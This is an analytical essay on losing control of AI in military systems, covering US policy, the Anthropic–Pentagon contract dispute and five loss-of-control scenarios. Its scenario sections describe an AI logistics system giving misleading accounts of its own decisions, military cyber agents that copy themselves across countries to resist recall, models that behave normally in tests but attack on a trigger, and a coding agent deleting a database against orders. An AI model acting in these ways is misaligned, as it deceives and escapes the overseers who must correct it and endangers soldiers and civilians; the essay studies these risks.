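# Loss of Control over AI in Critical Defence Systems: Scenarios, Evidence and Arguments

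## Defence systems that use AI, and what losing control of one means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, suggest targets, plan operations and attack or defend computer networks, and some plan to let it do more without a person approving each step. Loss of control means that the people accountable for such a system can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain what it does in the time they have. The subject combines two older fields, the safety engineering of weapons and the study of nuclear command, with the newer field of AI safety, which studies how capable AI systems might come to act against the wishes of the people who run them. The United States publishes more about its military AI than Russia or China does, so the public record is mostly American.

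Whether people can stop a machine depends first on their role in its decisions. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can step in. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Pentagon's 2012 policy defined an autonomous weapon system as one that can pick and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Such a weapon may or may not have a person on the loop.

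### What AI does now, what is planned, and who can override it

Decisions about nuclear war start with early warning. Satellites and radars detect a launch, computers combine the signals, and officers judge whether the attack is real. In the United States, early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that also carries launch orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes two rules that the network must satisfy together. Positive control means that the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, can always have them used exactly as ordered. Negative control means that nobody and nothing can use them without the president's order.

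Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme. But six months before the paper, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and he spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He also promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. Cotton's plan is consistent with Shanahan's assessment only if "directly" excludes tools that brief the people who decide.

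Shanahan worries more about systems near nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) than about launch. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them. A language model that helps an analyst summarise reports may shape what a president reads without the analyst or the president knowing it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gets worse under time pressure. The president can overrule any adviser, but that power helps little if the error is in an earlier summary that nobody has reason to question.

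Air and missile defence was the first area to let machines decide when to fire, and it has gone furthest in doing so, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Patriot batteries and the Aegis system on warships both have modes in which the computer engages incoming threats by itself while the crew watches and can stop it. Most of that automation consists of fixed rules, which engineers wrote long before the learned models that people now usually mean by AI. The operators of these systems publish little about how much they now use learned models in them.

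Battle management, the work of tracking forces and matching them to targets, is changing faster. AI models already pick out objects in imagery for Project Maven. In February 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude, the AI model made by his company, Anthropic. ("Department of War" is a secondary name that the Trump administration gave the Department of Defense in 2025.) In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, through software tools or machines, to reach a goal.

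Pentagon officials say that, for now, a human stays in the loop for critical operational decisions and AI does not select or strike targets by itself. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. The new doctrine treats a human in the loop as current practice but foresees systems in which AI starts actions while a human monitors it, known as a human on the loop. It says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

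In military cyber operations, it is harder to tell who has the authority to stop which systems. Amodei's list shows that AI is used in these operations, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023 that several other policies cover those capabilities (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

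Armed forces use machine learning in logistics for tasks such as predicting when aircraft parts will fail, and a planner or mechanic can ignore the prediction. Unmanned resupply is mostly still planned. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army guidance of 1 October 2026, under which the Army aims to field autonomous resupply craft, combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028. The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still a concept, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December that the project's leaders had given the department near-term deadlines for working out its details.

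### Harm that nobody authorised

When operators lose control of an AI defence system, the relevant concern is unauthorised harm, meaning harm that the system's lawful operators did not order and would not have approved. For a household robot, it is enough to ask whether it would harm humans if its operators lost control of it. A targeting system helps to kill people when it works as intended, so the answer would be yes even if its operators kept control.

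Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about harm of this sort in June 2026. His questions, which his office published, included how the Pentagon would keep autonomous systems from firing on American troops and what would protect civilians in the countries that host them. The 2012 directive uses a narrower term, "unintended engagements", for cases where a weapon attacks something its operators did not intend it to attack. Unauthorised harm also includes damage done without firing a weapon, such as when a cyber agent spreads from a military network into a hospital's.

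A launch on a false warning is a borderline case under the definition. A lawful leader gave the order, but relied on false information from a faulty system and would not have approved the launch knowing the facts. It makes sense to count that as unauthorised harm too. When a machine carries out an unlawful order as instructed, the problem is misuse, because the operator still has control of the machine.

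Unauthorised harm can result from malfunction or misalignment. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task without pursuing any goal of its own, as when software misreads a sensor and mistakes an airliner for a bomber. In misalignment, the system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or operators intended. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, say either could trigger a loss of control. They add that solving misalignment would not remove the danger, since nobody can guarantee in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. The two problems need different remedies, because a second sensor may catch a misreading but does little to stop a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

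### Definitions of loss of control

Researchers and governments disagree on how bad things must get before control counts as lost. Stix and colleagues compare two definitions that came out of broad consultation. In the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, under which control is lost when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if they could later regain that ability.

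An AI coding system deleted a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user had lost control under the European definition, because he could not reliably direct the system, but not under the other, because he could easily stop it. Stix and colleagues also looked to the defence sector for help and found that "loss of control" has several meanings there. It can mean a leak of information, a mishap in air combat, interference with command or an enemy seizing a weapon.

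Neither of the consensus definitions suits a weapon very well. Suppose that an air-defence battery shoots down an airliner and the battery's crew switches it off a minute later. The stricter definition does not apply, because the crew has fully regained control, even though the passengers have been killed. The European wording does cover this case, but it is broad enough to also cover a chatbot that cheats on a test.

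*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article published in Eurasia Review in October 2026, proposes a time-based test for defence. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope, within the time the mission allows. If they cannot, control has failed for that operation, regardless of any intent attributed to the machine or how easily they recover afterwards. The article has no official standing, but its test fits the problem better than the other two tests.

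Its example comes from logistics. An operator finds that a system is working from unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the suspension, so the operator believes the system has stopped. But a second agent, to which the system had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through another service until it is too late to cancel them.

The test therefore has to measure the whole response and not only the press of a button. Written as an inequality, it asks whether

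detection time + decision time + delivery time + confirmation time < time left before unacceptable harm.

Suppose staff need two minutes to notice a fault, three to decide what to do, one to send the order and two to confirm that every process has carried it out. This eight-minute response is fast enough for a convoy that leaves tomorrow but too slow for a missile that lands in five minutes. The same staff with the same software can therefore control one operation but not another. Average response times are also misleading, because a single slow response can be the one that matters.

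For an interceptor that must fire within seconds, no human can respond fast enough to satisfy the inequality. The article argues that people must instead set limits beforehand, enforced by mechanisms the AI cannot rewrite or bypass. It also distinguishes three findings that an inquiry might reach: the system exceeded its authority, people could not contain it in time, or the records are too poor to tell. In the third case, the article puts the burden on the operator, who should cut the system's permissions until there is evidence of control. That seems right for a weapon, though in wartime an enemy could trigger those cuts by deliberately destroying records and communications.

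A system's permissions are the actions people have authorised it to take, and its affordances are the actions its surroundings make possible. An AI agent that manages supplies may be authorised only to read a database but have a password that also lets it change the data, so it can do things nobody approved. Stix and colleagues advise developers and governments to restrict both permissions and affordances to what the task needs, and they count military settings as high-stakes.

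### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees instead of choosing between the definitions. The degrees depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

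Each degree is easy to imagine in defence. In a deviation, the supply agent described above might leave two units without spare parts before technicians cut its access within the hour. In a bounded loss of control, battle-management agents might keep assigning targets during a border crisis after their commanders have ordered a halt. Artillery hits a town, the other side retaliates, and the fighting lasts a week before both governments can stop it. Strict loss of control might follow from a false warning that starts a nuclear war which nobody survives. A nuclear war with survivors would count as bounded, so a bounded loss of control can still be catastrophic.

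The boundaries between degrees of loss of control are based on little evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but could estimate the economic cost of only 12. Four of the 12 end in extinction and one in large-scale war. The researchers used the same cost estimate to measure both severity and persistence, so their graph ranks the scenarios by cost alone. They set the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so none of them is an example of deviation, the lowest degree.

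Economic cost is also a doubtful measure for weapons. If an autonomous gun killed a busload of villagers, the incident would count as a deviation because the economic loss is small. A measure of unauthorised harm has to count deaths directly. The three degrees are still useful as a rough vocabulary because they distinguish a misrouted shipment from human extinction.

### The rules at the end of 2026

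The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful, but does not forbid autonomous weapons. The 2023 version added ethical principles, an approval flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it added no major new limits on development. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

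Critics say the directive's categories no longer match the technology. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could run fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy keeps a person involved. A new policy could remove that person without any change to the hardware. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

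On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. Tan described the update as still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises that systems in the field will be "robust, steerable, controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) nevertheless argues that the memorandum, which replaced one from the Biden years, puts speed of adoption ahead of governance. Gallego (2026) feared that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement over the use of force.

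In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement binds neither country. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires "positive human actions". Both statements concern the final decision to use nuclear weapons or the execution of that decision. Cotton's pledge also covers whatever informs the decision, but it is a general's testimony, not a treaty.

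By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. They promise to be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but Shanahan points out that the published version omits this passage. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and further consultations about them, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and governments had not agreed on one by the end of 2025.

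### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most concrete dispute over autonomous weapons has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told its officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He granted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run them and that proper oversight does not exist. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, answered that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The targeting doctrine of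 April, which includes completely autonomous systems, seems inconsistent with his claim that the department had no interest in deploying such weapons.

After the talks failed, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, which shut it out of defence work. NSPM-11 then made the principle general, ordering agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

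The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, sided with Anthropic in a case about the government's broader restrictions. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when ordered, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of operations, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign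 sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Hays's two nuclear rules help explain the parties' disagreement, although the case does not involve nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and the majority fear a failure of positive control, in which a weapon does not act on a lawful order, while Amodei fears a failure of negative control, in which a weapon acts where nobody wanted it to. Both are failures of command, but only the second is loss of control in the sense that people cannot stop a machine. A restriction meant to prevent the second can cause the first, and the majority gave that risk great weight.

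Seventeen former national security officials have asked the full court to reconsider, warning in a brief that the ruling will discourage developers from building in safeguards at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not yet decided, and Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

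## The main scenarios in which control is lost

Writers on AI risk seldom explain how people would lose control of a military system. Of the 12 scenarios whose cost Stix and colleagues could estimate, only two concern armed forces, and in both an AI coordinates military operations. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) criticise AI safety researchers for explaining why a superintelligent machine might be hostile to human interests but not how it would do large-scale damage. They add that military ethicists have concentrated on robots that kill and neglected software. Five scenarios are now specific enough to follow from start to finish. All five are hypothetical as described here, though parts of some have precedents.

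### A false output that people act on

Suppose an officer is on duty in an early-warning centre, where software judges whether an attack is under way. The software has been right in almost every exercise, but tonight it reports incoming missiles when there are none. A sensor may have failed, conditions may be unlike anything in the training data, or an enemy may have fooled the software. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes how an enemy could do this by corrupting the data a model learns from or by feeding the model fake sensor signals once it is in use.

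The software's good record in exercises is misleading, because exercises contain far more attacks than ordinary service does. Suppose the software catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in every thousand days without an attack. If half of all exercise days include a simulated attack, 99.9 per cent of its alarms in exercises are correct. If a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of its alarms in service are correct. An officer who trusts those alarms as she did in training will be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

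A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine illustrates the pressure an officer might feel. A command system called ARGUS reports that hostile intent is confirmed and that no human needs to verify it. It also reports that each minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent. A newly arrived colleague says the system was almost always right in training. Then another program reports a larger swarm of drones, and a planning program drafts strike orders that nobody requested. The officer cannot check the 42 per cent figure, and the apparent agreement between the programs is weak evidence if they all use the same faulty feed.

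Requiring a human operator's approval does not necessarily help. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator had to press a key to proceed. Because the messages rarely meant anything, operators got used to restarting it, in some cases dozens or hundreds of times a day. When real faults occurred, they pressed the key as usual, although they had full authority to stop the treatment. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

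Operators sometimes recognise false alarms, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he dismissed a computer's report of American missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that he had one alarm to weigh, time to doubt it and good reason to distrust a new system. An officer today might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. The Center also considers an operator who has to approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day, which leaves 43 seconds for each in a twelve-hour shift.

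If the false report concerns an aircraft, the victims are its passengers. If it concerns a nuclear attack and a leader believes it, the victims are the people of the country the leader strikes and, once it retaliates, the leader's own people. The officers still have the power to stop the response, but they lose control because they need more time to detect the error than they have before the harm occurs.

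### A logistics system that departs from its commanders' intent

Detection can also fail when there is plenty of time. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Ministry of Defence that hires a vendor to automate logistics across its supply chains. The system gets access to inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. Under economic and geopolitical pressure, the ministry deploys it quickly, with little red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system fail).

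The problem builds gradually, without a single fault to trigger it. The system pursues its efficiency targets aggressively, starts to reroute supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and buys goods in ways commanders did not intend. When officers ask about this, its explanations satisfy them but obscure how much it is deciding by itself. Over six months, the supply chain comes to depend on its choices, and overriding them would disrupt operations. When a disruption then occurs during a conflict, forward positions run short of supplies. The ministry discovers the weakness only after the fighting has begun, too late to correct it quickly.

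An invented example shows how an efficiency target could do this. A forward base uses 10 tonnes of ammunition a week in peacetime and would use 100 tonnes a week in battle. A system scored on keeping idle stock low might hold 20 tonnes there, enough for two weeks of peacetime use. That would look prudent in monthly reports, but it would last less than a day and a half in battle.

Several ordinary protections do not work here. An intrusion alarm will not sound, because the ministry gave the system its access. There may never be an incident to investigate, because the change is gradual. Bollinger and colleagues also found, from 14 expert interviews and their wider research, that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. They lose track of what it has done and hand over authority they never meant to give. The first victims are the ministry's own soldiers. The enemy kills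 them, but a shortage that their commanders neither ordered nor approved left them exposed.

The scenario combines two problems that need separate treatment. The first is a badly chosen performance target, which could produce the same shortage under an older planning program or a human manager paid a bonus for meeting it. An independent audit of stocks against war plans would probably catch this. The second, which arises only with an advanced AI, is that the system gives a misleading account of its own decisions. An audit that relies on its explanations would then miss the problem.

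Bollinger and colleagues say that this scenario requires only capabilities that already exist. They compare it to an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025, when a coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted and rebuilt the live system, putting a service out of action for 13 hours. The outage is a good parallel for an agent that uses the access it was given to do more than anyone wanted. But customers notice an outage at once, so it is poor evidence that six months of drift would go unseen. Bollinger and colleagues also acknowledge that no real loss-of-control incident of the kind they describe has been confirmed, so nobody has validated their framework against one.

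### One flaw at the top of an automated chain of command

Orders in an army pass through many people, a protection that a supply database lacks. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how a broad order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders to steer a ship, prepare a landing craft or fire at a target. Subordinates normally obey, since the army could not otherwise act as one, but they can question an order that makes no sense where they are, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. A corrupt or deceived general therefore cannot turn the whole force to his purpose.

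Automation removes these people from the bottom of the chain of command upwards. In the "loyal wingman" concept, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones, so there are no human wingmen to hesitate. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing a sector's air defences, and assigns manoeuvres and attacks to a swarm. Another machine could direct several such swarms. If this continued to the top, one commander would direct a network that carried out any order, whoever had really issued it.

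The scenario begins short of that extreme, when a few points in the network control a decisive share of the force. Torges names three possible triggers: an enemy hacks one of those points, an insider uses it to stage a coup, or an AI system in the network makes a catastrophic mistake or acts on its own goals. The corrupt order then spreads downwards at machine speed, and nobody along the way is responsible for questioning it. An attacker would not need to control the whole army. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Torges's article, notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

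A simple calculation shows what the officers contribute. Suppose that a corrupt order must pass through five officers, and that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of compromising each of them. If these chances are independent, the chance of compromising all five is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Now replace the officers with five copies of one AI model, and suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has a flaw which the attacker can exploit. Whatever works on one copy works on all of them, so the chance is 1 per cent. That is 100 million times higher, even though each copy is exactly as reliable as the officer it replaced.

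Most of the difference comes from assuming that the officers fail independently. Real officers go to the same academies and read the same intelligence, so a single forged report might deceive all five. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the human chain fails about one time in a thousand, and the copies are ten times as dangerous rather than 100 million times. On the other hand, an army of people suffers more betrayals and mistakes, though each does less damage. The chance that an attacker can compromise at least one of the five officers is about 4.9 per cent, against 1 per cent for any of the copies.

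*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that people who think differently notice things that a shared model cannot detect. Using models from several makers would help if they were trained on different data. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders would also help, because artificial subordinates would no longer have the perfect loyalty that Torges assumes. But all copies of the model would still refuse or comply together. An enemy who learned how to trigger a refusal could disable the force, which is a version of the failure that the appeals court feared in Anthropic's case.

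Correction fails because the people who would normally object are no longer there, and the attacker may control the only channel through which a commander could order a halt. IAPS also warns of models that behave normally in tests but attack friendly forces when they detect a particular signal. The people harmed could be the force's own soldiers, its government or the civilians it was meant to protect. This scenario counts as loss of control only when a hacker, a usurper or a faulty system has taken the machines from the legitimate commander. A criminal order from that commander would be misuse. Torges suggests borrowing safeguards for such networks from nuclear command.

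### Military cyber agents that spread beyond recall

Dubber and Lazar are concerned with fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. They compare losing control of a single robotic weapon to an industrial accident, because a rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent.

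They give two reasons why a state would want such an agent and would aim it at the electricity, fuel and water that civilians depend on. The first is coercion, because threatening those services gives a government leverage over its rivals. The second is retaliation. An agent that can act without orders could serve as what they call a "cyber dead hand", striking back after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would push governments to field such agents before fully testing them.

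Control could be lost if a deliberate deployment went wrong, or if an agent escaped from the laboratory before anyone meant to use it. In both scenarios, the agent copies itself to computers in many countries. Its developers may have designed it to do so to make it harder to destroy, or it may have found by itself that copying helps with its task. Parts of the model could run on different machines, with spare copies of each part elsewhere, so that if a defender removed some, the rest could restore them. Dubber and Lazar expect the agent to persist, barely visible and only occasionally active.

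An order to stop may not reach every copy of the agent. Its military purpose makes this worse, because an agent built as a dead hand has to keep working after it loses contact with its own government, so it will also keep working if that government wants to recall it but cannot reach it. Seizing one computer or cutting one cable would achieve little, because defenders would have to find every fragment and could never be certain that they had. The victims would be hospital patients, households and businesses in any country with vulnerable networks, including the one that built the agent.

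Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too brittle to work for long without supervision. They reply that software can handle networks more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and arrives with labels. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 were only a few hundred kilobytes each and could not adapt, yet together they caused more than $14 billion of damage. The second objection is that defenders would notice a large model moving around. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced organisations without being detected in time. The third is that states could agree on a ban, which Dubber and Lazar think would be impossible to verify because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable and lose their value once disclosed.

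The worms are convincing evidence that malicious software can do great damage far from where it started, but weaker evidence that such software can't be stopped. A researcher halted much of WannaCry's spread within a day by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran, although an adaptive agent might not have such a simple weakness. Running one large model across distant, unreliable machines is also slow, as Dubber and Lazar concede, but they call this an engineering problem that a well-resourced state might solve within a few years.

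How hard a military cyber agent would be to stop depends largely on where its model runs. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most capable models run through a small number of cloud providers. Those companies could cut off an agent that relied on them. An agent that carried its own model would avoid this weakness but would need a lot of good hardware to hide on. The claim that such an agent could be damaging and hard to remove is therefore well supported, but the stronger claim that it could survive every effort against it is a forecast about engineering.

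### Automated systems that escalate against each other

In a fifth scenario, every system works as its owners intended. Two rival states place automated air defences, drones and electronic jammers along a border. Each has programmed its systems to respond to an attack promptly and with slightly more force than the attacker used, to deter another attack. Then a drone strays across the border, or a radar mistakes a flock of birds for a drone, and one state's system fires.

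Suppose that each reply comes after 30 seconds and is 20 per cent stronger than the last attack. The commanders need eight minutes to understand what is happening and get an order to every unit, like the staff in the earlier example. In that time there are 16 replies, and the attacks grow to about 18 times the strength of the first (1.2^16). If each reply were instead 20 per cent weaker, the attacks would fade to about 3 per cent of that strength. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the two sides' rules together amplify an attack or damp it. Neither government can work this out in advance, because each keeps its rules secret.

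In 2018 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that failures in automated target selection, fire control or responses to incoming aircraft could cascade into accidental fighting, which ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* describes as his greatest concern. A military expert interviewed by Rodriguez expects swarms that react to an enemy faster, and on a larger scale, than people could coordinate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) adds that rival military AIs will probably first interact in a real crisis, because no country will reveal its best systems beforehand.

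Stopping is harder than in the other scenarios because one side cannot do it alone. A commander who orders his systems to hold fire leaves his troops exposed while the other side's systems keep shooting. He has to reach his opponent, persuade him that the first shot was an accident, and agree on a moment to stop. Meanwhile, soldiers and civilians die on both sides of the border, and the losses give both governments new reasons to continue a war that neither chose.

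Slower systems or rules that force a pause after the first exchange would make such a spiral less likely. But if only one side pauses, the other gains an advantage, so a state is unlikely to adopt a pause unless its rival does.

### Access plus a catalyst

Two of the five scenarios do not involve a machine with goals of its own. A false warning needs only a fault or a trick, and an escalation spiral can happen between systems that do what their owners told them to. In two others, misaligned goals are only one possible cause. A hacker or a shared defect could also cause trouble in an automated chain of command, and an error in the code that limits a cyber agent's targets could also produce a runaway agent.

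The logistics scenario does require misalignment, but only in the sense that the system pursues an efficiency score instead of what its commanders want. The system need not be hostile or care about its own survival. Why a system might have more dangerous goals is a separate question, and most of these scenarios would remain possible even if no system ever had them.

Stix and colleagues argue that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI system has, or could get, enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause loss of control as soon as a catalyst occurs. People may create that state by giving the system wide access in a high-stakes setting, or the system may create it by getting around its restrictions. The catalyst is either misalignment or malfunction.

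Stix and colleagues give a harmless example of a malfunction. When users asked early GPT models about a certain odd string of letters, one produced an explanation of the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare in its training. Nobody planned this fault or could easily have predicted it. To stay safe, a system would have to go its whole service life without a serious fault of this kind. Stix and colleagues therefore call every deployment "a roll of the dice" and think it highly improbable that a society in a state of vulnerability would escape loss of control forever.

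This argument moves too quickly from some malfunction to a catastrophic one. Every large computer system malfunctions, and almost all of its faults are as trivial as the odd string. What matters is how many of them get past the safeguards. If p is the yearly chance that this happens in one system, then for N independent systems over T years

chance of at least one loss of control = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T).

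Suppose that a system malfunctions 100 times a year and that one malfunction in 100,000 gets past every safeguard. The chance of losing control of it is then 0.1 per cent in any one year and about 3 per cent over 30 years. With 100 such systems, the chance of losing control of at least one over 30 years is about 95 per cent. But if better safeguards halved the yearly risk every year, that chance would never rise above about 18 per cent, however long the systems ran.

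All these numbers are invented, and Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the real ones. Loss of control is very likely if the yearly risk does not fall quickly and many systems are in a state of vulnerability for a long time, but the calculation supports their conclusion only under those conditions. They have a decent reason to doubt that the risk would keep falling, because the system, its permissions and its surroundings all change during its service life, and each change can bring back a danger that earlier safeguards had dealt with. By "loss of control" they mean at least bounded loss of control here, and smaller deviations would happen much sooner.

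Stix and colleagues think loss of control could be avoided through what they call suspension, in which it remains possible for years but safeguards, monitoring and emergency plans prevent it. Nuclear weapons suggest this can work for a long time, because governments have been able to destroy each other by mistake for decades and have not done so. But it is unclear from that record how much was skill and how much was luck. Stix and colleagues expect the same difficulty with AI, since people may not know whether their safeguards are preventing a disaster or whether no catalyst has yet tested them.

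### Whether governments will hand over control

These scenarios all depend on governments giving AI systems enough access to be dangerous. An invited commentary in AI Frontiers from June 2026 argues that no government is likely to let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, now or later. Its technical reasons are that an enemy might manipulate the system's inputs and that there is no data from nuclear wars to train it on. Its legal reasons include the American policy statement and the understanding between Biden and Xi.

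Its political argument is stronger than its technical and legal ones, because technology and laws can change. Leaders are very confident in their own judgement and would not give AI the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear strikes. AI helps them find moving targets among thousands of objects, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen long in advance.

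These are good but not quite conclusive reasons to doubt that a president will sign an order handing the launch decision to a computer. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes the American defence expert Adam Lowther, who has suggested that the United States may need an automated, AI-based strategic response system to keep its deterrent credible. The article describes those who discuss such ideas as a minority. Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever its benefits.

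But none of the five scenarios requires a machine with launch authority. In the early-warning scenario, a human leader gives the order based on false information from a machine. AI Frontiers accepts much of this and concludes that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons. The remaining disagreement is about whether people who still formally make the decision can lose control of what informs it.

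E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* (2022) argues that AI can change a military decision even when a human makes the final choice, because the decision results from a long process rather than a single moment. According to Shanahan, American doctrine gives nuclear command five essential functions, including planning, force management and decision-making. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that algorithms will write the lists of options given to commanders under pressure, and that these lists will omit better solutions. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient.

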